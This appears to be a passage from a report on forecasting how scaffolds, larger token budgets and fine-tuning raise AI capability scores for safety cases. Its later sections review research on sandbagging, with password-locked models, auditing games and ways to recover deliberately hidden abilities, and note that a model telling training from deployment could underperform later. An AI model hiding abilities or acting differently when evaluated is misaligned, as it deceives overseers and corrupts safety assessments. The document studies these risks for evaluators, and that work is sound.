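A scaffold can also change how many tokens a model uses per solved task, even when its score stays the same. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, so an attacker with a fixed token budget could solve about twice as many tasks with Pi.

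Public leaderboards cover more scaffolds than any single experiment, but under less controlled conditions. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the benchmark. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a gap of 29.8 points. Starace cites a forecasting study that found nearly the same gap for that model, which scored 33% with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot.

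Three submissions combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same named scaffold at different dates, and they solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. A forecaster who assumes that a named scaffold always gives the same gain would miss this difference of 23 percentage points. However, the model weights may have differed between these submissions. Fewer than half of all submissions carried a single usable model label, and labels did not always include a date suffix, so entries under one name could come from different releases. Some teams also worked harder than others, so Liu and colleagues do not claim that the scaffolds caused the differences.

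### Do evaluators' scaffolds lag behind commercial ones?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each tuned for its maker's own models. If these agents draw out much more capability than the scaffolds evaluators use, published evaluations understate what any paying customer can already do.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a direct test from February of that year. METR's usual scaffolds are ReAct and Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate them. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action. METR had already measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and of GPT-5 in Triframe, and for this test it measured them again in Claude Code and Codex.

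Neither of the commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, performed significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR bootstrapped its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have been worse.

METR checked for faults that could have held the commercial agents back. It rescored some correct answers that the grading software had rejected over spaces and line breaks. It also suspected that Claude Code needed more tokens, so it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary estimate barely changed. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a related model that might suit Codex better, but doubted that using it would more than double the time horizon. The test therefore does not rule out a moderate advantage, and even a gain somewhat short of doubling would be important in a safety case.

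METR attributes this result to the lack of a human user in its tasks, since people mostly use these products interactively and often check the agent's work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help to a nonexistent user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled attacker could do while supervising and correcting the agent, and a case covering such an attacker needs a test with human participants.

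The dispute continued on the forum LessWrong, where the April 2026 post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argued that much of the practical progress in AI coding during 2025 had come from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. Its writers thought METR's scaffold was "almost certainly worse" and that METR's chart had underestimated the best available systems since May 2025. They corrected the post after a reader pointed out that METR had tested both products, though one writer still found the result surprising. A METR employee confirmed the tests and added that METR had also tried other scaffolds from the research literature.

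The critics were wrong about what METR had tested. They also complained that METR had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models precisely, and METR staff agreed that this was a real problem. The shortage of long tasks also makes the scaffold comparison so uncertain that METR could have missed a moderate improvement.

Results from September 2026 show that a general-purpose scaffold can severely limit a model's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need, so it is not simply the share of games solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same OpenAI model, 62.7% and 99.9%, published on the same day.

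The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts a long history so the model can keep using it. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. With the reasoning setting held fixed, the differences between the harnesses are as follows.

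| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter's better scores also cost less to obtain at every setting. At the maximum setting, the run cost about $26,000 in the Standard harness and $17,000 in the Provider Adapter.

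OpenAI had explained the mechanism in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and compacted the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

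Both features were already part of OpenAI's products, so a safety case should count the gain as existing ability that a weak test missed, and should leave it out of any allowance for future inventions. ARC Prize reasonably used a plain interface to compare models from different developers on equal terms, but a score from that interface is a poor starting point for estimating what a customer could get from one of those models.

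Comparing scores from different harnesses can also make a new model's progress look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's best score in that harness was 62.7%.

### What makes a scaffold gain large or small

The most obvious influence on the size of a gain is the starting scaffold. The gain is large when that scaffold lacked something the model needed, such as memory or enough turns to finish, and usually smaller when it already worked well.

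Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects performance more than the choice of model does. Much of their evidence comes second-hand from leaderboards and company reports. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold made for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one. Anyone who tests with the general-purpose scaffold could therefore underestimate what the model can do, but a developer that already uses the specialised one should not add the 34-point difference to its forecast.

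In another of their examples, which starts from a more competent scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro when testers moved it from a standard scaffold to Claude Code. METR found no such advantage for the same model and product on its own tasks. The different tasks and starting scaffolds may be enough to explain the disagreement, but a flaw in SWE-bench Pro may also have contributed. Before Dan and colleagues repaired the benchmark, a frontier model with internet access had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. It still solved only 237 of those tasks once the researchers blocked the site they came from. A scaffold with better web access could raise a model's score on such a test without making the model better at programming.

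A scaffold also adds less to a model that has already been trained to plan and use tools. Stronger models are not always less sensitive to the scaffold. Starace predicted that they would be before collecting his data, but he found the opposite. On the harder questions, once he excluded the interrupted runs, Opus 4.7 had the largest gap among the Anthropic models, although it was the most capable of them. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only about 6 points. The developer's methods may therefore matter more than the model's general strength.

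The kind of task also matters. Developers train models heavily on programming, so a scaffold may add little there. METR thought more easy improvements might remain on tasks outside that training, so a small gain on coding tasks is weak evidence that the gain would also be small on a dangerous task the developer never trained for.

Scaffolds also suit some models better than others. Liu and colleagues found pairs of scaffolds whose ranking reversed when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o, and concluded that no fixed correction can remove the scaffold's influence. Forecasters face the same problem with models that don't exist yet, because a scaffold that added 10 points to the last model's score may add 3 or 20 to the next one's.

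More tasks do not solve this. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and separated lasting differences between models from differences that appear only in particular scaffolds. Let M be the variance, or statistical spread, that comes from lasting differences between models. Let S be the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better, and k the number of scaffolds tested. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a benchmark's ranking of models is

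M ÷ (M + S/k).

A reliability of 1 means that the ranking of models would not change with other scaffolds. If M and S are equal, reliability is 0.5 with one scaffold, however many tasks the evaluator adds, and 0.8 with four. On the benchmarks studied, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.1. The measure of agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of models ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, so evaluators can't infer much from one benchmark about how much the scaffold matters on another.

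The formula does not measure gains that all models share, which a safety forecaster needs to know. If a new scaffold raised every model's score by 20 points, the models' order and the reliability would stay the same, but every model would be 20 points closer to a capability threshold. An evaluator should therefore test several earlier models in several scaffolds and report each gain separately, including any gain shared by all the models.

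## Measuring gains from more computation at use

The same model in the same scaffold can also score higher when someone lets it work longer. An attacker needs no knowledge of AI to get this gain, only money and a higher token limit.

A tester can use the extra tokens in two ways. *Serial* use puts them into one long attempt, in which the model can explore, test its work and correct mistakes. *Parallel* use spreads them over several independent attempts, any one of which may succeed. With 10 million tokens, a tester could run one attempt of 10 million or ten of 1 million. If a task takes at least 3 million tokens of work, all ten short attempts will fail. If it takes only 200,000 but depends on a lucky idea, ten attempts will probably do better than one.

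### Scores as a curve over budget

METR (2026) treats a model's score as a function of the money, tokens or time used to get it. One number describes the model well enough if the score levels off at a low budget, but if the score keeps rising, a single number mostly reflects where the tester stopped. Testers often don't report where they stopped. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers checked 61 sources that reported scores on seven benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget.

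To show whether a curve is still rising where the test ends, the AISI researchers calculate its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The cap is the largest budget tested. A doubling is about 0.30 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so dividing the score's rise over the last doubling by 0.30 gives the slope in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model scores 57% at 5 million tokens and 60% at the cap of 10 million. The slope is 3 ÷ 0.30, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. If the line continued, the model would score about 70% at 100 million tokens, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

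The researchers call the remaining growth weak if the slope is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or less than 0.3 points for the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes out of 500 attempts are enough to exceed that threshold. With only 12 tasks, one late success out of 60 attempts gives a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase. A flat end to the curve on a small test is therefore weak evidence that more tokens would not help.

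### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The AISI study covered up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The researchers ran six of them on five benchmarks using the same ReAct scaffold, and added earlier results from two sets of cyber tasks. Each model made five attempts at every task under each set of conditions. The scaffold compacted long histories, and the model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right.

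The researchers then compared scores at their own caps with scores at the budgets that other evaluators typically use. Where the typical budget was a range, they used its upper end.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
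| TerminalBench: tasks at a computer's command line | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: programming tasks | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench: answers to medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The errors on the two large gains are almost as big as the gains themselves, so the averages are a poor guide to any one model. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain because the study used only 12 problems from the benchmark's public set, and some of them may have been in newer models' training data.

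The table shows smaller gains on software tasks than AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. The two results cover different parts of the curves. On SWE-Bench Pro, the table counts only gains after 16 million tokens, so it excludes the entire rise from 1 million to 10 million. On TerminalBench, the two ranges overlap only between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens.

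The units probably differ too. The 25% must be a proportional rise, because the same post gives about 22% for Humanity's Last Exam, which is more than the paper's entire gain in percentage points. A proportional rise of 25% would take a score from 40% to 50%, a gain of 10 percentage points. A forecaster should allow for this gain when starting from a score at 1 million tokens, but not from one at 16 million, which already includes it.

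The average gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they were not. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and less where feedback is slow or noisy. A gain measured on hacking tasks may therefore overstate the gain in biology, where a wrong instruction might be discovered only after weeks of lab work.

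The scoring also favours the model. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later gave a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks. A user who cannot recognise the right answer would get less from the model than the curves suggest.

### One long attempt or many short ones

The researchers also estimated the effect of splitting a total budget equal to the cap among ten attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The estimated success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but only from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench and by about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

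HealthBench scores appeared to level off when models worked for longer, yet HealthBench had the largest gain from separate attempts. A plateau under one way of using tokens therefore does not show that the model has reached its limit. Part of the HealthBench gain may be an artefact, because the language model that graded the answers gave noisy scores. The researchers argue that the errors cancel out on average, but keeping the best of ten scores selects for errors that raise the score. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is less likely to be an artefact, because in a check its grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers.

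*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) offers an explanation for why longer attempts and repeated attempts have different effects. The number of tokens a given model needs to solve a task falls within a fairly narrow range. Below that range nearly every attempt fails, so repeating attempts adds little. The average score over many tasks still rises smoothly, because each increase in the token budget reaches the range for a few more tasks.

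Very long attempts can also become inefficient. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with the simple strategy of making independent attempts and keeping the best. After the first few compactions, the agents' ratings rose no faster with extra tokens than would be expected from that strategy. On one packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions did better than one long session or ten short ones. These tasks were open-ended, meaning a solution can always be improved, so the result may not carry over to tasks with a single right answer. Still, an evaluator who tries only the two extremes may miss the best way to divide a budget.

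### Results on cyber tasks

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

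Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If a $10 attempt succeeds one time in five, each success costs $50 on average. This figure is high when the budget per attempt is small, because almost every attempt fails, and should fall as the budget grows. It rises again when testers keep paying for attempts that went wrong much earlier. An attacker with little money would do best near the budget where the cost per success is lowest, but a rich attacker who needs only one success may spend far more.

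AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. The 59% appears to be relative to the number of steps completed with the smaller budget. On a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens, and AISI later reported an average of 16 steps in runs of up to 100 million. That gain is roughly 60% of the original 9.8 steps, but only about a fifth of the full attack.

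AISI saw no plateau in that study, though for several models it had only five runs above 10 million tokens. The June paper found plateaus for two models on the company network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have plateaued because it couldn't get any further in the attack, and Claude Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of it.

The token budget also changes how fast the frontier appears to move. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates their abilities but keeps results comparable over time. AISI puts the frontier's 80% time horizon at about 2 hours with that limit and about 14 hours with 50 million tokens. A forecaster can use these two figures to estimate what a larger budget might add to a future model.

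For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If a horizon doubled every five months at 2.5 million tokens, a trend 60% steeper would double it about every three months. A forecast based on the smaller budget can therefore start too low and rise too slowly.

The horizons are rough estimates. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, so a 2-hour horizon at that budget does not mean frontier models fail at all longer tasks.

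A sevenfold rise also represents a larger or smaller gain in ability depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's software tasks and found that progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the same is true of AISI's tasks, a rise from 2 hours to 14 represents a greater gain in ability than a rise from 3 minutes to 21.

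### Why newer models gain more

Until late 2025, allowing more tokens often made a cyber test more expensive without improving the result. According to AISI, many models lost track of what they had done, could not recover from failures and planned poorly over long periods. A model with these weaknesses uses its extra tokens to repeat itself or build on an early mistake. Newer models can benefit from the extra tokens.

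*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* separates the improvement between generations into three parts, using the five main benchmarks and a set of capture-the-flag tasks:

- reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, rose on all six;
- reliability, the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks, rose on every benchmark except HealthBench;
- efficiency improved on four of the six, where newer models solved tasks with fewer tokens.

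A newer model's ability to solve harder tasks matters most for a safety margin. An old model may gain little from a larger token budget because the remaining tasks are beyond it, while its successor can solve some of them with enough tokens.

The pattern was strongest on the capture-the-flag tasks, where the rank correlation between a model's release date and its gain per tenfold increase in tokens was 0.94. A correlation of 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one. The correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on the other two. Newer models also tended to gain less from splitting a budget across separate attempts, because they made better use of a single long attempt.

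A margin set on older models can be too small for a newer model that gains more from extra tokens. Suppose a developer finds that its current model gains 5 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a twentyfold increase, or about 1.3 tenfold increases, so it adds 6.5 points, and the developer sets a margin of 7. If the next model gains 15 points per tenfold increase, the same change adds 19.5 points, which is 12.5 more than the margin.

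Using the predecessor's slope can also overestimate the next model's gain. If the next model already scores close to the test's maximum at the small budget, it has few points left to gain from a larger one.

Short tests may reduce the uncertainty once the new model exists. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive model generations using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. Their full evaluation used five runs of 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks. But they also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Short runs can therefore show that one model is stronger than another without showing what either could do with fifty times the budget.

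### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI and METR have both timed or estimated how long skilled people take to complete their tasks. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens that any tested model had needed for a solution. The relationship with human time followed a power law:

tokens needed = a × (human time in hours)ᵇ

Here *a* is the number of tokens needed for a one-hour task, and the fitted exponent *b* was roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs five times as many tokens if *b* is 0.7, and ten times as many if *b* is 1. If a one-hour task needs 300,000 tokens, a ten-hour task needs between 1.5 million and 3 million, so a test with a limit of 2.5 million may cut the model off before it can finish.

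A fixed limit therefore tends to hide success first on the longest tasks, which often matter most in a safety case. No model in AISI's tests completed the simulated attack on a company network with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that the attack would take an expert about 20 hours, although it estimated 14 in an earlier paper.

The same post gives a rule of thumb that a minute-long task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These round figures do not fit the exponent. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so even with an exponent of 1 the tokens should rise 60-fold, but the rule of thumb implies a rise of about 1,000-fold. An author who used the rule to set a budget for week-long tasks could greatly overestimate the tokens needed.

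Other measurements are less clear-cut. *Think Fast* (2026) measures how hard a question models can answer without writing out their reasoning. It expresses difficulty both as the time humans need and as the number of reasoning tokens models use when they do write it out. A tenfold rise in human time went with about 15 times as many tokens, an exponent slightly above 1. Human time is a poor predictor of token use on individual tasks. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest correlation between human difficulty ratings and token use on 500 SWE-bench tasks. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The power law is useful for setting the budget of a whole test, but should not be used to decide when to stop a single run.

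The law also does not predict the gain from a larger token budget. If tokens were the only limit, a twentyfold increase would let a model complete tasks at least 20 times as long. The frontier horizon in AISI's cyber tests rose only about sevenfold, so something besides the budget limited the models.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests that a model at first uses more tokens because it is doing longer tasks, and its cost stays at about the same fraction of a person's. Past a certain task length, it has to spend a growing fraction of the human cost for each further improvement. In easily checked work, for example, eight times the computation might only double the horizon. At that rate, a twentyfold budget would multiply the horizon by about 2.7, whereas proportional growth would multiply it by twenty. The observed sevenfold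 rise lies between the two, which suggests that AISI's larger budget went partly to longer tasks and partly to improvements with diminishing returns. Redwood's curves use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't measure where returns begin to fall.

### Do the gains run out?

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reaches a conclusion that seems opposite to AISI's. It groups public benchmark results by the number of tokens used and averages the ten best scores in each group. Performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models from every period studied. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis as a fellow with the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it does not necessarily represent the institute's view.

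The analysis also estimates how much extra inference compute makes up for less training compute. To reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much computation needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to match performance. The two token counts differ by a factor of only about 14 (1.2 orders of magnitude). Both figures fit an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of one to two orders of magnitude.

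Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 8.5 at a rate of 1.4, or by about 12 at a rate of 1.2. These figures are illustrations, because a rate from exam questions may not hold for hacking. The rate also varies with the task. Of two OpenAI models released together, the larger gained about five times as much as the smaller from extra tokens on a scientific programming benchmark, while the smaller gained more on a customer-service one. Counting tokens also ignores the additional computation that a larger model usually uses for each token.

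The two sets of findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. AISI gave the same models more tokens, whereas Ruiloba Portilla compared different models that used different amounts. If inefficient models use the most tokens, scores in such a comparison can level off as token use rises, even though each model would improve with a larger budget. Ruiloba Portilla's token totals also appear to cover whole benchmark runs, which would leave only thousands of tokens for each question. AISI's cyber runs allowed millions for each task. Its other tests included repeated answers, which Ruiloba Portilla left out.

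The studies largely agree where they overlap. On Humanity's Last Exam, AISI found that without feedback five of six models levelled off before 5 million tokens, and that newer models did not clearly gain more per tenfold increase in tokens. Ruiloba Portilla likewise found no consistent trend in the gain per token, though newer models generally reached their best scores at larger budgets. It is still unclear where the curves flatten for long tasks that a model can check as it works. AISI has not reached that point for most models on its cyber tasks, and the plateau on exam questions is not a reason to assume that those models are close to one.

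### Why next year's budget will be larger

To work out how many tokens an attacker's money will buy next year, a forecaster needs to know how fast prices fall. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of AI ability fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The estimate is unstable, because a weighted average gives a factor of about 32,000, which drops to 27 when one unusual group of models is left out.

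Even the lowest of these figures is probably too high for a case about a single model. It tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is often a newer, smaller model. The relevant price for the case is that of running the same weights, which falls only as hardware and serving software improve. Someone who always wants the best available performance may even pay more over time. METR cites research that found frontier performance required ever higher spending.

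The slope can be used to estimate how many points a fall in token prices would add. For a model that gains 15 points per tenfold increase in tokens, halving the price adds about 4.5 points at the same spending, and a tenfold fall adds 15. These estimates hold only if the curve stays straight and the attacker spends the savings on longer attempts. A developer can check whether the curve stays straight by testing the model today with as many tokens as the developer expects the attacker to be able to afford at the end of the period.

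## Measuring gains from further training

Prompts, scaffolds and larger token budgets leave a model's weights as they are, while further training changes them. The work can take a handful of examples or as much computation as pretraining, and a forecaster should separate three kinds:

- bringing out an ability: the model can already do the task but fails when asked, perhaps because it answers in the wrong form, and a few correct examples fix this;
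- adding knowledge or skill: the model has never seen a company's private software, so someone trains it on the manual and thousands of worked examples;
- reasoning training: the model attempts a great many hard problems, often in mathematics or programming, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that reach the right answer.

If a few training examples bring out an ability, the model already had it, so the estimate of its abilities at release should include it. Added knowledge can count as a later gain if the actor in the scenario has the data and the money. Reasoning training is the hardest to classify because developers do so much of it themselves before release. You can't tell from a score alone which kind of training raised it. This is also true of the rise from 5% to 30% that METR measured after OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4.

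### Testing elicitation on a hidden ability

To tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability or teaches it, researchers need a model whose ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used models that imitated a much weaker model unless given a password. They fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back. METR also suggests using password-locked models to check an elicitation procedure.

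On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. A model can't learn to program from one example, so a large improvement after so little training suggests that it already had the ability.

Recovery depended on the quality of the examples. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote them, the locked model performed better than Llama 7B but did not regain its full ability. When the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise good answers, simple reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance, unless the examples were too poor. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write its examples.

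*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared more techniques, including worked examples in the prompt, on locked models. Methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026).

Researchers at UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic then ran an adversarial version of the test (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models, some of which hid an ability, and a second team tried to identify those. The second team classified one of the five correctly when it could not train the models, and two when it could. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every model that was hiding an ability, but the team still did badly at detection because this training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. This is a bigger problem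 for an auditor looking for deception than for a forecaster, who should use the higher score whether or not the model was hiding an ability.

The two studies differ on how far the effect spreads. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one set of problems also unlocked others, even some locked with a different password. In the adversarial test, training on examples from one evaluation did not restore performance on another. The red team had built its models to withstand investigation, which may explain the difference. A careful evaluator will therefore train on examples of the task being tested.

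Correct examples may not exist for the hardest tasks. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tests whether weaker AI models can supply the examples and judge the answers. When the supervising model was moderately weaker, fine-tuning on its examples recovered nearly all of the stronger model's ability. When it was much weaker, fine-tuning had to be followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit the scoring instead of doing better work. The method also depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment, because otherwise it could perform well in training and underperform again later. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* adds that the study used short, single-step tasks, so the result may not carry over to long agent work.

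Jang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning failed on models they had trained to resist it, but supervised fine-tuning on correct examples recovered the ability.

A newer approach needs access to the weights but no examples of good work. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, told four models to answer 400 questions correctly, then gave them an incentive to answer wrongly. They compared the activity of the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and switched off a small share of the heads whose activity had changed most. This recovered more of the suppressed performance, on average, than switching off randomly chosen heads, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was answering honestly.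 But choosing the heads requires a sample of honest answers, which an evaluator would not have if the model underperformed in every test.

### If a model underperforms on purpose

Prompting is not an adequate test for a model that might hide an ability, so a developer should fine-tune the model on good examples before relying on a low score. Some doubt remains even then, because in all of these experiments people had trained or told the models to underperform. Taylor and colleagues caution that it may be easier to draw out the abilities of such models than those of a model that underperforms because of goals it acquired during training.

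Any points the developer recovers belong in the score at release, because the model has the ability from the first day. An attacker without fine-tuning access may be unable to use it, but a case about harm from the model itself has to assume the full ability.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous an attacker could make the model by training it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good reinforcement-learning software, data from the relevant field and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. The researchers took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's most effective internal methods to train the larger gpt-oss model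 for biology and for cybersecurity.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three openly released models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own o3. It had placed o3 below "High", which in biology means that a model would meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that it was also below High.

In biology, training raised many scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing questions and partly because it became more capable. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

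Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The score on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning and two ways of using several attempts, but none added more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to what limited the original model in each field. The biology model gained from answering questions it had previously refused and from learning to search the web. On the hacking tests, the original model never refused, and searching helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses in agent work, such as poor time management, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to avoid these. Forecasters should therefore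 not assume that a fine-tuning gain measured in one field will be the same size in another.

OpenAI concluded that the release added little risk, and the study contributed to its decision to go ahead. The argument is fairly strong for hacking, since every version scored poorly on the hardest tests. It is weaker for biology, because nobody measured how far below the High level o3 was, and OpenAI had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A fine-tuned model that matches o3 on outside tests could be just below the High level.

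The study may also underestimate what others can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, that their scaffolds were simple, and that further pretraining on material OpenAI had filtered out might add more capability. However, they did not fine-tune the competing open models, so the comparison exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers already have.

The study measured the capabilities a skilled attacker could get from gpt-oss using mid-2025 methods. Its result is a far better starting point for a forecast than a test of the released version, but it doesn't account for methods invented since.

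### What reasoning training is worth

Reasoning training shows how large a later invention can be. OpenAI introduced o1, which it called a reasoning model, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain in three steps:

1. Fit a curve to the scores of one developer's models against their pretraining compute.
2. Read off how much pretraining compute would have produced the reasoning model's score.
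3. Divide that by the compute used for the model it was probably built on.

For o1 and its likely predecessor GPT-4o, the estimated gain on difficult science questions was about 9. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. Epoch AI calls them highly uncertain, partly because developers do not say which earlier model they built each new one on.

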